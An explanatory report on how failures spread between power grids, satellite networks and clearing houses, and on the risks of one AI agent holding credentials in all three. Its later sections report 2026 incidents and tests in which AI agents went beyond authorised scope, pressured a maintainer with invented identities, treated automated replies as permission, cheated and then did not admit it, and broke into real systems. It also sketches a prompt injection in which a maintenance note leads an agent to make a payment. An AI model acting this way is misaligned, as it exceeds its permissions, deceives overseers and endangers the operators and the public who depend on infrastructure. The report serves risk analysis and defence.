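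Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, brought the two approaches together. They connected a model of the Polish grid to a communication network, disabled 5% of the nodes and varied how many grid nodes had a communication link. A control centre could use the links to find overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before the lines failed. The researchers tried three designs:

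- In the first, communication nodes had reliable batteries and survived any blackout. More links made the grid more robust.
- In the second, a communication node was more likely to fail the more power its area had lost. More links still made the grid more robust.
- In the third, generators and customers lost their connection as soon as their communication node failed. More links made the grid more vulnerable, as in Buldyrev's model.

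Korkali and colleagues call the third design the most pessimistic and say it departs substantially from industry standards. The disagreement is therefore largely about what a substation does when it loses contact. A communication link is mostly a benefit if the substation then keeps supplying customers under local control, but it adds another way to fail if the substation shuts down. An operator can find out which happens by disconnecting the substation's communications during a planned test. The same question applies to losing an AI agent that helps run the substation, because a substation that comes to depend on the agent moves closer to the third design.

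Operators can also reduce the damage after a cascade has begun. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) proposes a two-step method. The first step identifies failures that are unavoidable because the equipment has already lost its physical connection. The second redirects power so that the remaining communication nodes have enough to operate and no line overloads. In many simulated cases, the method came close to the best possible result.

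### What the models can and cannot predict

The models are most useful for comparing designs. They give good reason to expect that two networks will fail sooner and more suddenly than either would alone if they depend on each other at every site and have no backup. They also show what an operator needs to find out, above all whether a site stops working when the site it depends on fails.

These network models cannot predict the size of a particular blackout. The 61% threshold holds for very large random networks with four links per node. In a smaller network close to its threshold, one random failure may cause a collapse while another of the same size does not. The location of the failures also matters. In a 2010 study by Hines and colleagues, disabling ten random nodes cut off 20% of demand on average, but disabling the ten that carried the most power cut off 72%. An intruder or an AI agent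 with a bad objective may target those nodes rather than random ones.

The models also cannot predict how long a cascade will take, because they count rounds of failure. A round could last seconds in a power grid and days in a ground station with a full fuel tank.

None of these models includes a satellite or a clearing house. The 77% threshold for three networks does not apply to the three sectors, because a clearing house is a single institution with one or two data centres rather than a network of thousands of nodes. Many of its links also behave differently from those in the models. A late payment may do no harm if the recipient has enough cash or can borrow from its bank. For these links, an operator learns more from a list of what each organisation needs, who supplies it and how many hours or days the organisation can go without it than from these models.

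## Cross-sector failures that have happened

Past failures show which of these links have mattered and where the damage stopped. Failures have spread from a satellite network to wind farms, from a blackout to card payments, and from a cooling system to a futures market. There is no evidence that an AI agent caused any of the events described here.

### Italy, September 2003: a doubtful example

The most often cited cascade between power and communications, the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003, probably did not happen as network researchers describe it. Buldyrev and colleagues used it to introduce their model of two networks that depend on each other. In their account, power station shutdowns disabled internet nodes, and the loss of those nodes shut down more power stations. Many later papers repeat this claim.

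UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, gave a different sequence of events in its final report on the blackout, published in April 2004. At about 3:01 am, a heavily loaded line in Switzerland arced to a tree and disconnected. Its load moved to other lines, including a second Swiss line that could carry the extra power for only about 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, the Swiss coordination centre phoned the Italian operator and asked it to reduce imports. Italy cut them by about 300 MW, which was too little, and at 3:25 the second line arced to a tree too. The remaining lines into Italy disconnected within seconds. Italy had been importing roughly a quarter of its electricity, so the frequency fell, generators shut themselves down, and the grid collapsed about two and a half minutes later.

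In this sequence, no failed internet node contributed to the collapse. The phone call got through, and UCTE criticised the operators' lack of urgency and the size of the reduction they agreed on. The timing also makes the popular account unlikely, because a telecoms site with even five minutes of battery power would have kept running until after the grid collapsed. Power cuts did disable communications later, which may have slowed the restoration. In Sicily, restoration took until the evening.

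Buldyrev's paper includes a map of Italy that shows simulated failures spreading between the power grid and the internet. The researchers linked each internet server to the nearest power station without establishing which stations needed which servers. The paper's mathematics doesn't depend on this example, but the Italian blackout is not evidence that real grids fail this way.

### Two satellite failures and who noticed them

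On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, intruders disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the US company Viasat. Viasat reported a month later that they had got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems. They then sent valid management commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. The satellite was undamaged. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union blamed Russia.

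Some of the modems connected wind farms, and the German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines went on generating with little loss of electricity, because each has a local controller that adjusts the blades and stops the machine if something goes wrong. Germany's cyber security agency saw no danger to the grid, since grid operators had other ways to communicate. But a turbine that stopped with a fault needed a technician on site, and Enercon took until mid-April to reconnect more than 95% of the turbines.

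On 26 January 2016, the US Air Force was removing its oldest GPS satellite from service when a fault in the ground software sent wrong data to about 15 of the others. GPS keeps its own time, and the satellites broadcast a small correction that receivers use to convert it to universal time. That correction was wrong by about 13.7 microseconds. Positions remained accurate because receivers calculate them from GPS time itself. The Air Force confirmed the problem at 12:49 am Colorado time and fixed it at 6:10 am, although some users had trouble for about 12 hours.

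Whether users noticed depended mainly on how much error they could tolerate:

- Some mobile networks need neighbouring base stations to agree to within about 3 microseconds. Chronos, a British company that monitors timing equipment, reported a flood of alarms from telecoms customers. Many clocks rejected the sudden jump and continued on their internal oscillators, so an alarm did not always mean a loss of service.
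- Digital radio in parts of Britain suffered interruptions, because its transmitters have to broadcast in step.
- On a 60-hertz grid, 13.7 microseconds shifts a voltage measurement by only about 0.3 degrees.
- A trader allowed an error of 100 microseconds would still have been within the limit.

An error ten times as large would have shifted the grid measurement by 3 degrees and put the trader over the limit. That single wrong value could then have affected telecoms, power and finance at the same time, which would have been a common-cause failure.

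### Texas, February 2021: two systems that made each other worse

Texas gets much of its electricity from gas, and much of its gas equipment runs on electricity. In February 2021, extreme cold damaged both systems. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and NERC investigated together and published their report in November 2021.

The cold froze gas wells and processing plants, which reduced the fuel reaching power stations, and it froze equipment at the stations themselves. Early on 15 February, the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, protective relays would have disconnected many more generators, and the whole Texas grid might have collapsed. ERCOT prevented this by ordering utilities to cut power to customers. The cuts reached 20,000 MW at the worst point.

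Some of those customers were gas facilities. Many had never told their utility that they were critical, so the utilities cut their power too. This reduced the gas supply further, and more power stations ran short of fuel. According to the US Energy Information Administration, gas production in Texas fell by almost half within days.

The loop between gas and power failures contributed to the blackouts but was not their main cause. The investigators attributed about 44% of the generator failures across the region to freezing equipment and about 27% to problems with gas supply. Most of the lost gas production was due to the cold or to precautions against it, and only about a fifth was due to lost electricity. Protecting the gas facilities from the power cuts would have reduced the blackouts but not prevented them.

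ERCOT's orders to cut power lasted almost three days, until the weather warmed and power stations returned. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Texas has few connections to other grids and could import only about 1,000 MW, while its neighbours to the north and east, hit by the same cold, imported up to 13,000 MW from regions with spare power.

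The failure also disrupted payments between electricity companies, which ERCOT settles. Wholesale prices stayed at the legal maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour for days, and companies whose own plants had failed had to buy at that price. On 1 March, more than a week after the power came back, Brazos Electric, the state's largest electricity cooperative, filed for bankruptcy owing ERCOT nearly $2 billion. ERCOT in turn could not pay other companies in full.

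### Spain and Portugal, April 2025: from the grid to phones and card payments

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 pm. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, convened an expert panel, which published its final report in 2026. The panel attributed the collapse to a combination of oscillations, weak voltage control, differences in how plants regulated voltage, and generators that disconnected in rapid succession.

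Voltage in Spain rose too high, and some power plants shut down automatically to protect their equipment. Lines that carry less power tend to raise the voltage, so each shutdown pushed it up further and disconnected more plants. The grid collapsed completely less than half a minute after the first large losses of generation. Automatic systems disconnected customers as the frequency fell, but this also reduces the load on the lines, which doesn't lower the voltage and can raise it. The cascade stopped at the French border, where protective equipment disconnected the lines. Apart from a small area near the border, France kept its power and could help Spain restart.

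Telecoms failed much more slowly, as buffer times ran out. The internet company Cloudflare measured traffic about 50% lower in Portugal and 60% lower in Spain straight after the collapse, and about 90% and 80% lower five hours later. The first drop was mostly due to homes and offices losing power. The later decline is consistent with phones and mobile sites running out of battery, although traffic figures alone can't prove this.

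Card payments need electricity at the till and a working connection to the bank, so many shops accepted only cash. CaixaBank's researchers estimated that card spending in Spain fell by about a third over the day. Central financial institutions were less affected, and the Madrid stock exchange continued to trade. Card payments failed in shops without generators, and backup power at a clearing house would not have helped their customers pay.

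Portugal restored its grid shortly after midnight and Spain at about 4 am.

### A cooling failure and a software update

CME Group, the largest operator of derivatives exchanges, runs its main trading system from a data centre near Chicago owned by another company, CyrusOne. On the evening of 27 November 2025, the cooling failed and the servers overheated. Trading in CME futures on shares, government bonds, oil and gold stopped worldwide for more than ten hours. According to accounts in the following weeks, the cooling failed because staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather.

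CME had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it, because early information suggested that the fault would be brief. Switching has its own risks, such as lost orders, so the decision was not obviously wrong at the time. But it is hard to predict how long an outage will last from the existence of a backup, unless someone has decided when to use it. The market was quiet because of Thanksgiving. On a busier day, traders who could not adjust their positions might have lost much more.

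The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 affected far more organisations at once. CrowdStrike sells security software that has deep access to its customers' computers. At 4:09 am UTC, it sent a small configuration file to Windows machines. The file required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to use the missing input, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed by then.

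The CrowdStrike outage was a common-cause failure, not a cascade. All the affected machines had received the same file, and those that ran another operating system or were switched off during the 78 minutes it was being distributed were unaffected. A staged release could have limited the damage, since CrowdStrike would have seen the first few thousand machines crash before sending the file to the rest.

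Failures cascaded within some organisations. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its system for assigning crews could not catch up. Repairs were also slow because crashed machines couldn't receive a corrected file, so staff often had to restart them by hand.

### The disruptions of November 2026

Between 12 and 16 November 2026, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had serious outages. Users in the United States filed 6.4 million outage reports in one week, according to Fortune's *Outage*. Some people suspected that AI was the cause, partly because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July.

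Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact believed superintelligence ("SI") could be responsible for the incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Mullin also said he was 98% certain that the incidents were unrelated and were not cyberattacks. A Republican senator said that if this was a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", according to Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026).

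**Microsoft.** The first outage began on 12 November and took down email and other Microsoft 365 services for 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a hidden defect in the gateway servers that pass traffic to its email service. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* reports that Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said the defect came from a fix the company had distributed in July. The defect caused no trouble for more than three months. Load tests had missed it because they mostly used older machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer machines.

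Then about 14% of the servers' capacity was out of service, an automatic system moved traffic from the Teams chat service onto the same gateways, and North America reached its daily peak. Servers stopped responding. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* reports that their traffic moved automatically to the remaining servers, which also failed, until more than 80% of the servers in North America were down. Redistribution, which normally protects the service when a few machines break, spread the overload, much as the extra links in the sandpile model can. Engineers had to remove each server, restart it, install a correction, restart it again and return it to service.

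The outage spread to other sectors through organisations that rely on Microsoft. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports cancelled operations and disrupted cancer referrals in Britain's National Health Service, and problems in courts in Singapore and the Philippines. Some hospital staff went back to paper records.

On the afternoon of 13 November, controllers at 17 of the 22 US centres that direct high-altitude traffic began getting unreliable radar and radio signals. The FAA stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 pm, nearly five hours after the trouble began. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the agency's old network equipment was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Much of the network traffic came from a radio site in Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been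 installing a new router. The network recovered once L3Harris blocked that site and a radar site in Texas.

The parties still disagree about the cause. Presenting a preliminary analysis to Congress on 1 December, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said a fault in the main fibre-optic line, which the technician did not know about, kept the router from configuring itself. The technician "ultimately forced it through", and the router flooded the network over a backup copper line, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. L3Harris (2026) instead describes an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. The maker of the new router says it worked as the installer had configured it. Cisco, which made the older routers, concluded that L3Harris had put devices with a certain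 broadcasting feature in the wrong part of the network and was slow to detect the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*.

Each company has a reason to blame another. WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress* reports that installers had put in the same devices at least 68 times without trouble, which Bedford's explanation accounts for and a simple incompatibility does not. However, the router in Texas had also malfunctioned, and Bedford did not mention a faulty line there, which complicates his explanation. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris. He told senators that the company would not hand over its logs, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026), but L3Harris says it has provided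 full access to them.

The number of cancelled flights is also uncertain. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations but said the ground stop had not directly caused all of them. Duffy put the number at more than 18,000. The Straits Times reported a similar figure from the analytics company Cirium, but that figure covers three days and includes flights that left more than three hours late (*United Airlines says technology outage that delayed departures has been resolved*).

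On 16 November, a software bug slowed transactions for several hours at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank. An FBI official traced the bug to a software release from earlier that day, according to a Fox Business report cited in Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. Other banks were slow only in transactions with Chase, and the payment network Zelle remained fully operational, according to statements collected by Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*. Because customers of those other banks also noticed delays, it looked as if several banks had failed.

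**United Airlines.** The same afternoon, United could not give pilots the final aircraft weights they need before take-off. The outage lasted more than 90 minutes and led to 811 delays and 28 cancellations, according to Boston 25 News' *United Airlines resolves brief system outage; flights resume* (2026). United said there was no sign of a cybersecurity problem but did not explain what had failed.

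By early December, no inquiry had found that AI caused any of the four failures. Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and AI agents. The day after the ground stop, Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" (IBTimes UK, *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*), and in a later analysis he blamed an installation done by a person. United has published no cause, so there is no evidence that AI was involved in its failure, but AI has not been ruled out.

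Some security specialists suggest an indirect connection. AI models now find software flaws faster than companies can safely fix them, and hurried fixes may cause outages, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article. This is plausible in general, and Microsoft's defect did come from a fix. But nothing published shows that AI had found the flaw Microsoft was fixing or that Microsoft had hurried. The theory doesn't fit the FAA's failure, because the new router was part of a long programme to replace copper lines.

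### Where the failures stopped

The durations in the table are approximate, and several of the failures had effects that lasted longer.

| Event | Path | Duration | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2003 | Swiss power lines to the Italian grid | Up to 18 hours | Lines into Italy disconnected, which protected the rest of Europe |
| GPS, 2016 | Ground software to satellites to telecoms and radio | Up to 12 hours or so | Corrected data; clocks that ignored the jump |
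| Texas, 2021 | Gas to power and back, then to market payments | Almost 3 days of ordered power cuts | Controlled power cuts, then warmer weather |
| Viasat, 2022 | Satellite network to wind farm monitoring | Weeks | Local controllers in the turbines |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | One update to many sectors directly | 78 minutes, then days of repairs | Withdrawal of the file, then repairs by hand |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Power to telecoms and card payments | Up to 16 hours | Disconnection from France; backup power at key institutions |
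| CME, 2025 | Data centre cooling to financial markets | Over 10 hours | Restored cooling |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Gateway servers to email to hospitals and courts | Almost 24 hours | Repairs to servers in batches; paper records |
| FAA, 2026 | Telecoms network to air traffic | Nearly 5 hours | Two sites blocked |
| JPMorgan Chase, 2026 | One bank to its transactions with others | Several hours | Other banks' separate systems |
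| United Airlines, 2026 | Internal system to departures | Over 90 minutes | Not published |

At least five of the eleven failures began with an authorised change: the retirement of a GPS satellite, CrowdStrike's file, Microsoft's July fix, the FAA's router and, if the FBI official is right, JPMorgan's software release. Checking who sent the command would not have prevented any of these five. The Viasat intruders had no authorisation, but the modems accepted their commands as valid. An AI agent with write access would make the same kinds of authorised change, probably more often.

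Bad changes also spread much faster than people could repair them. CrowdStrike distributed its faulty file for little over an hour, but repairs took days because staff had to fix machines one at a time. The Viasat modems failed within hours, and replacing them took weeks. To estimate how much damage an agent could do, an operator should therefore count the devices the agent could make impossible to repair remotely.

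Backups helped when they didn't depend on what had failed. A turbine's local controller works without a satellite link, and hospital staff can use paper records when email is down. The FAA's backup line, however, carried the flood of messages, and Microsoft's spare servers took on the overload and had the same defect.

We can't estimate from these events how often failures cross between sectors, because they are well known for the trouble they caused. A blackout that a ground station gets through on battery power is rarely reported. None of these failures passed through a grid, a satellite network and a clearing house in turn. The GPS error came closest to affecting all three sectors at once, through a single source of data that they shared.

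## What changes when one AI system can reach every sector

All three sectors would share an AI agent with credentials in a grid, a ground station and a clearing house, as they share the GPS time signal, but the agent could also send commands. It would add a common cause of failure, a path between sectors that had no link before, the ability to act in all of them at once, and objectives that trade one sector's safety for another's gain. No such agent is publicly known, so the examples of these effects are simplified and hypothetical. The evidence on how real agents behave comes mostly from tests.

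### One cause, three failures

Reliability engineers have estimated joint failures with the beta-factor method since the 1970s. Let *p* be the chance that one system fails in a given year, and *β* (beta) the share of those failures whose cause hits every system at once. For three systems with the same *p*, the chance that all three fail is about

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)³.

The first term covers failures from a shared cause, and the second covers three separate failures in the same year. If *p* is 1% and *β* is 10%, the first term is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, and the second is 0.009³, which is less than 1 in a million. The total is about 1 in 1,000. If the three systems were independent, it would be 0.01³, or 1 in a million.

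| Share of failures with a common cause (*β*) | Chance that all three systems fail in a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |

The comparison understates the difference because three separate failures in one year may be months apart, while a common cause makes all three systems fail at about the same time.

The formula also shows why making each system more reliable helps less than people might expect. If better maintenance cuts *p* from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of three independent failures falls by a factor of 1,000. With *β* still at 10%, the chance of a joint failure falls only by a factor of ten, to 1 in 10,000. Cutting *β* to 1% instead would reduce the chance of a joint failure by about as much without improving the individual systems.

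Nobody has measured *β* for AI systems, so the 10% is only an illustration. Engineers often use values between 1% and 10% for duplicated hardware, but experience with valves and sensors is weak evidence about language models. An agent's *β* probably depends on the type of error. Misreading the label of one breaker would affect only the grid, whereas a faulty model update could affect the agent's work in all three systems. A developer could run the agent in simulators of all three, introduce the same faults in each, and count how often it fails in all of them, though the result would cover only the faults the developer thought to introduce.

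Giving each sector its own agent lowers *β*, but not to zero if the agents run on the same model. Operators may not know what their agents share. Thapa and colleagues found that the tools for listing an AI system's components are still immature.

### A path between sectors that had none

Fuel and cash reserves often give a ground station's staff days or weeks to respond to a blackout or a late payment. An agent that works in several sectors links them without this buffer, because it can read information in one sector and act on it in another within seconds.

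Computer scientists call one form of this the confused deputy problem. A deputy is a program with its own permissions that does work for others. It is confused if someone without those permissions can get it to misuse them. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, which turns source code into a working program, had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory that also held the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one of them chose the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's.

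An agent with access to both a ground station and a clearing house could become a confused deputy. Suppose an outsider's note in the station's maintenance records contains an injected instruction about a payment. The station's software stores the note as ordinary text. The agent reads it and later sends the clearing house a request, using a valid credential and staying within its permissions. Both systems' access checks work as designed, but neither detects that the request began with an outsider's note in another sector. Many agents also keep their own notes for later tasks, so days may pass between the reading and the request.

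A mistake can spread the same way without an attacker. Suppose the agent finds that alarms in a substation usually clear by themselves after maintenance, and saves a rule to ignore alarms for an hour after any maintenance work. The rule is reasonable for the substation, but at the ground station an alarm during that hour may mean that a technician has left the antenna out of alignment.

Thapa and colleagues describe a longer chain, in which a manipulated demand forecast leads to wrong instructions to power plants, then to relays disconnecting equipment, and finally to outages in several systems. They present this as a possibility and do not cite a case where it happened.

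### Three control rooms and one agent

Thapa and colleagues contrast physical cascades, which can take hours and leave operators time to respond, with failures that AI systems pass on at the speed of software. They argue that the important interval is from the start of the unsafe behaviour until someone confirms that it has stopped. A fast alarm is of little use if staff then need half an hour to interpret it.

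Suppose a control room needs 2 minutes to detect a problem, 5 to check the alert, 5 to reach the person in charge, 5 to get a decision and 3 to carry it out, or 20 minutes in total. An agent that makes one wrong change a minute in each of three sectors makes 60 changes in that time. A grid operator who completes these steps first can stop the changes only in the grid, and may not know that the agent also works in other sectors or whom to call there.

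Each operator also sees too little to recognise the pattern. Suppose three control rooms each get two unexplained but harmless anomalies a day. A day has 144 ten-minute periods, so the chance of an anomaly in any given period is about 1 in 72. If the anomalies are independent, all three rooms will have one in the same period only about once in seven years, so three at once are a strong sign of a common problem. But each operator sees only one routine anomaly and has no reason to report it to a clearing house.

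When several sectors are disrupted at once, one may also lose the help it would normally get from another. France could help Spain restart its grid in 2025 because France still had power. A grid operator who loses the usual communications might turn to a satellite link, but an AI agent with access to both systems could already have disrupted that link.

### When one sector's gain uses up another's reserve

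An agent pursuing an objective that covers several sectors can weaken one of them without making a mistake or following an attacker's instruction.

Suppose an agent has to minimise the combined cost of running a grid and a ground station. Electricity is expensive on hot evenings, so the agent runs the station's backup generator for six hours on each of four evenings. The grid avoids starting an expensive power plant, and the combined cost falls. But the station's fuel reserve also falls, from 48 hours to 24. If a 30-hour blackout follows before the next delivery, the station goes down for the last six hours, when the original reserve would have lasted throughout.

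Every command was within the agent's permissions, and the agent did what its objective rewarded. The objective included the price of electricity but no value for unused fuel. Reserves are especially vulnerable to this kind of optimisation because they look like waste when nothing is going wrong.

Suppose a power company has posted $60 million in collateral with a clearing house, and an AI agent lowers the requirement to $40 million so that the company can buy fuel. A blackout becomes less likely, but if the company defaults and leaves a loss of $55 million, the clearing house is $15 million short. Its risk managers might well have rejected this exchange, but neither sector's records show both the lower blackout risk and the larger possible loss.

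Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain why clear instructions may not prevent such results. The user sets the goal, but the agent chooses the means and changes them as new information arrives, so its actions can be unexpected. They add that an agent from an outside developer may accept risks that its user would not, and that such differences are hard to identify. An agent in three sectors might treat risk the same way in all of them, although a settled payment is harder to reverse than a change to a voltage set-point.

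Thapa and colleagues list objectives that an AI system pursues in ways that violate its operator's intent, especially in conditions its developers did not expect. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system can do this without being hostile. More resources or more freedom of action can help a system reach many different goals, though they stress that not every capable system will seek either. Cross-sector access matters here because it puts more resources within the system's reach.

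An operator can reduce the problem by making each sector's minimum reserve a fixed limit that the agent may not trade off against other goals. This protects only the reserves that the operator lists, and it doesn't cover interactions between separate agents. For example, Darius and colleagues describe a hypothetical smart grid in which trading agents end up colluding on the energy market without agreeing to.

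### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

Several incidents and tests in 2026 showed that agents sometimes go beyond the work people have authorised, which makes these risks larger.

The best-documented incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July, it gave agents a security challenge on simulated company networks, in 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

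In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a human maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance, with no reliable technical barrier as a backup.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the agents did not break out of their test environment. Some task descriptions were also faulty and implied that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. This probably explains only part of the behaviour, because an agent also went out of scope in some runs where it had everything it needed. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack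 but did not explain how they could use the open internet.

Two details bear directly on cross-sector access. One agent left public messages that told other agents how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them, although nobody had designed a link between those runs. AISI stopped the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but the first unsanctioned actions dated from three days earlier. A payment made on the first day would usually have been final by then. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no monitoring built to watch the agents as they worked.

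In September, AISI published a follow-up that offered similar opportunities only in simulation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had again switched off the filters. When it rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets outside that list.

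Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An operator who relies on an agent to ask before acting therefore has to make sure that only a person with the right authority can answer, and that silence or a vague reply counts as a refusal.

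OpenAI, however, reports that in its own tests in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. Both findings can be true, because AISI used difficult attack tasks with the filters off, while OpenAI tested ordinary work. A model may behave better than its predecessor on ordinary tasks but worse when the task is hard and the permitted methods fail. Infrastructure operators have to worry about both situations, since the permitted methods may not be enough in an emergency.

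AISI reports that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. It defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules. The rate was 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards, so an operator can't rely on asking the agent what it did.

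In four other incidents, Claude models reached real systems during security tests. Anthropic says the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The company scanned its transcripts for similar cases, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no others as severe. Help Net Security also reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and obtained non-public files. The portal is part of a real public service, though it does not control physical infrastructure.

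### What the tests leave open about infrastructure

No agent in these tests or incidents controlled a breaker, a satellite or a settlement system, or had credentials from a grid operator or a clearing house. The test networks also had no protective relays, safety controllers or payment limits. We therefore don't know how often an agent with legitimate access to several sectors would use its access to one sector for a task in another.

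The percentages don't measure how often agents fail in normal use, because AISI chose hard tasks, switched off filters that customers would normally have, and in July allowed open internet access. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, so they were not independent events. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

It is also unclear whether the agents treated the situation as real. AISI names this as the main limitation of its September simulation, because a model that detects signs of a test may behave differently. The results could be too high if the model takes more liberties in what looks like a game, or too low if it behaves better under observation. The July incident doesn't settle the question, because although the agent's actions affected real people, AISI has mixed evidence on whether the agent treated those actions as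 part of a fictional exercise.

The results support the narrower claim that an agent can leave its authorised scope without an attacker or an instruction to do so, and that its developer may not know in advance which tasks will lead to this. Operators therefore have little reason to assume that an agent with credentials in three sectors will keep its work in them separate just because its instructions require it.

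### The sceptical case and the replies

A grid, a ground station and a clearing house normally have separate owners, networks and staff, so an agent that misbehaves in one has no easy way into the others. Their equipment also differs. Thapa and colleagues, who take the risk seriously, acknowledge that a technique from office networks works on industrial equipment only if whoever uses it knows the protocol, the physical process and the particular site. AI may make that knowledge easier to acquire, but it is still needed.

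In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face. Some experts blame careless testing more than AI. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the agents did what their training rewarded and that the isolation was "extremely lax", according to Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026). Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, attributed the incident to negligence, not to a super-capable AI.

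Research on cascades is also thin. In their August 2026 review, Thapa and colleagues kept 226 sources, of which 157 dealt with new AI capabilities for attack and defence and only 23 with the spread of AI-related failures between systems. They call the evidence on spread "comparatively sparse" and conclude only that AI plausibly adds new connections and speeds up failures. Darius and colleagues, who worked with scenarios, say that research on the systemic risks of interacting AI is just beginning. Sienicki and Sienicki add that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the rest. For example, a test in which an agent attacks a software project doesn't show that it would open breakers, and an opened breaker doesn't show that a clearing house would fail.

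The point about segmentation is persuasive for an agent that starts in one sector and has to break into the others, but much weaker for one that holds credentials in all three, because the operators have already given it access. Diverse equipment still helps against a technical fault, such as a bug that affects one type of controller. It helps less against a bad decision, since the agent has a working tool for each kind of equipment.

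Even the first claim is now weaker. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had separate corporate, management and research domains. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

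AISI obtained this result with the models' safeguards disabled and no security team responding. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first getting past the outer machines, so the test is weaker evidence about segmentation than it seems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. It also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The security company Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges and solved none in the most difficult category.

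Misra and Guerrero-Saade are probably right about poor isolation, but this isn't very reassuring. OpenAI's test environment was too weak, Anthropic's testing partner left a simulation connected to the internet, and AISI gave its agents open access without live monitoring. All of them specialise in AI or its security, and a utility with a small IT department is unlikely to make fewer configuration errors. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy argues in POWER that infrastructure operators should treat the incidents as near-misses, because models from separate companies were involved. He says AI may need minutes to exploit a weakness, while operators need months to recover. Siemens Energy sells security services to such operators, so it benefits if they agree.

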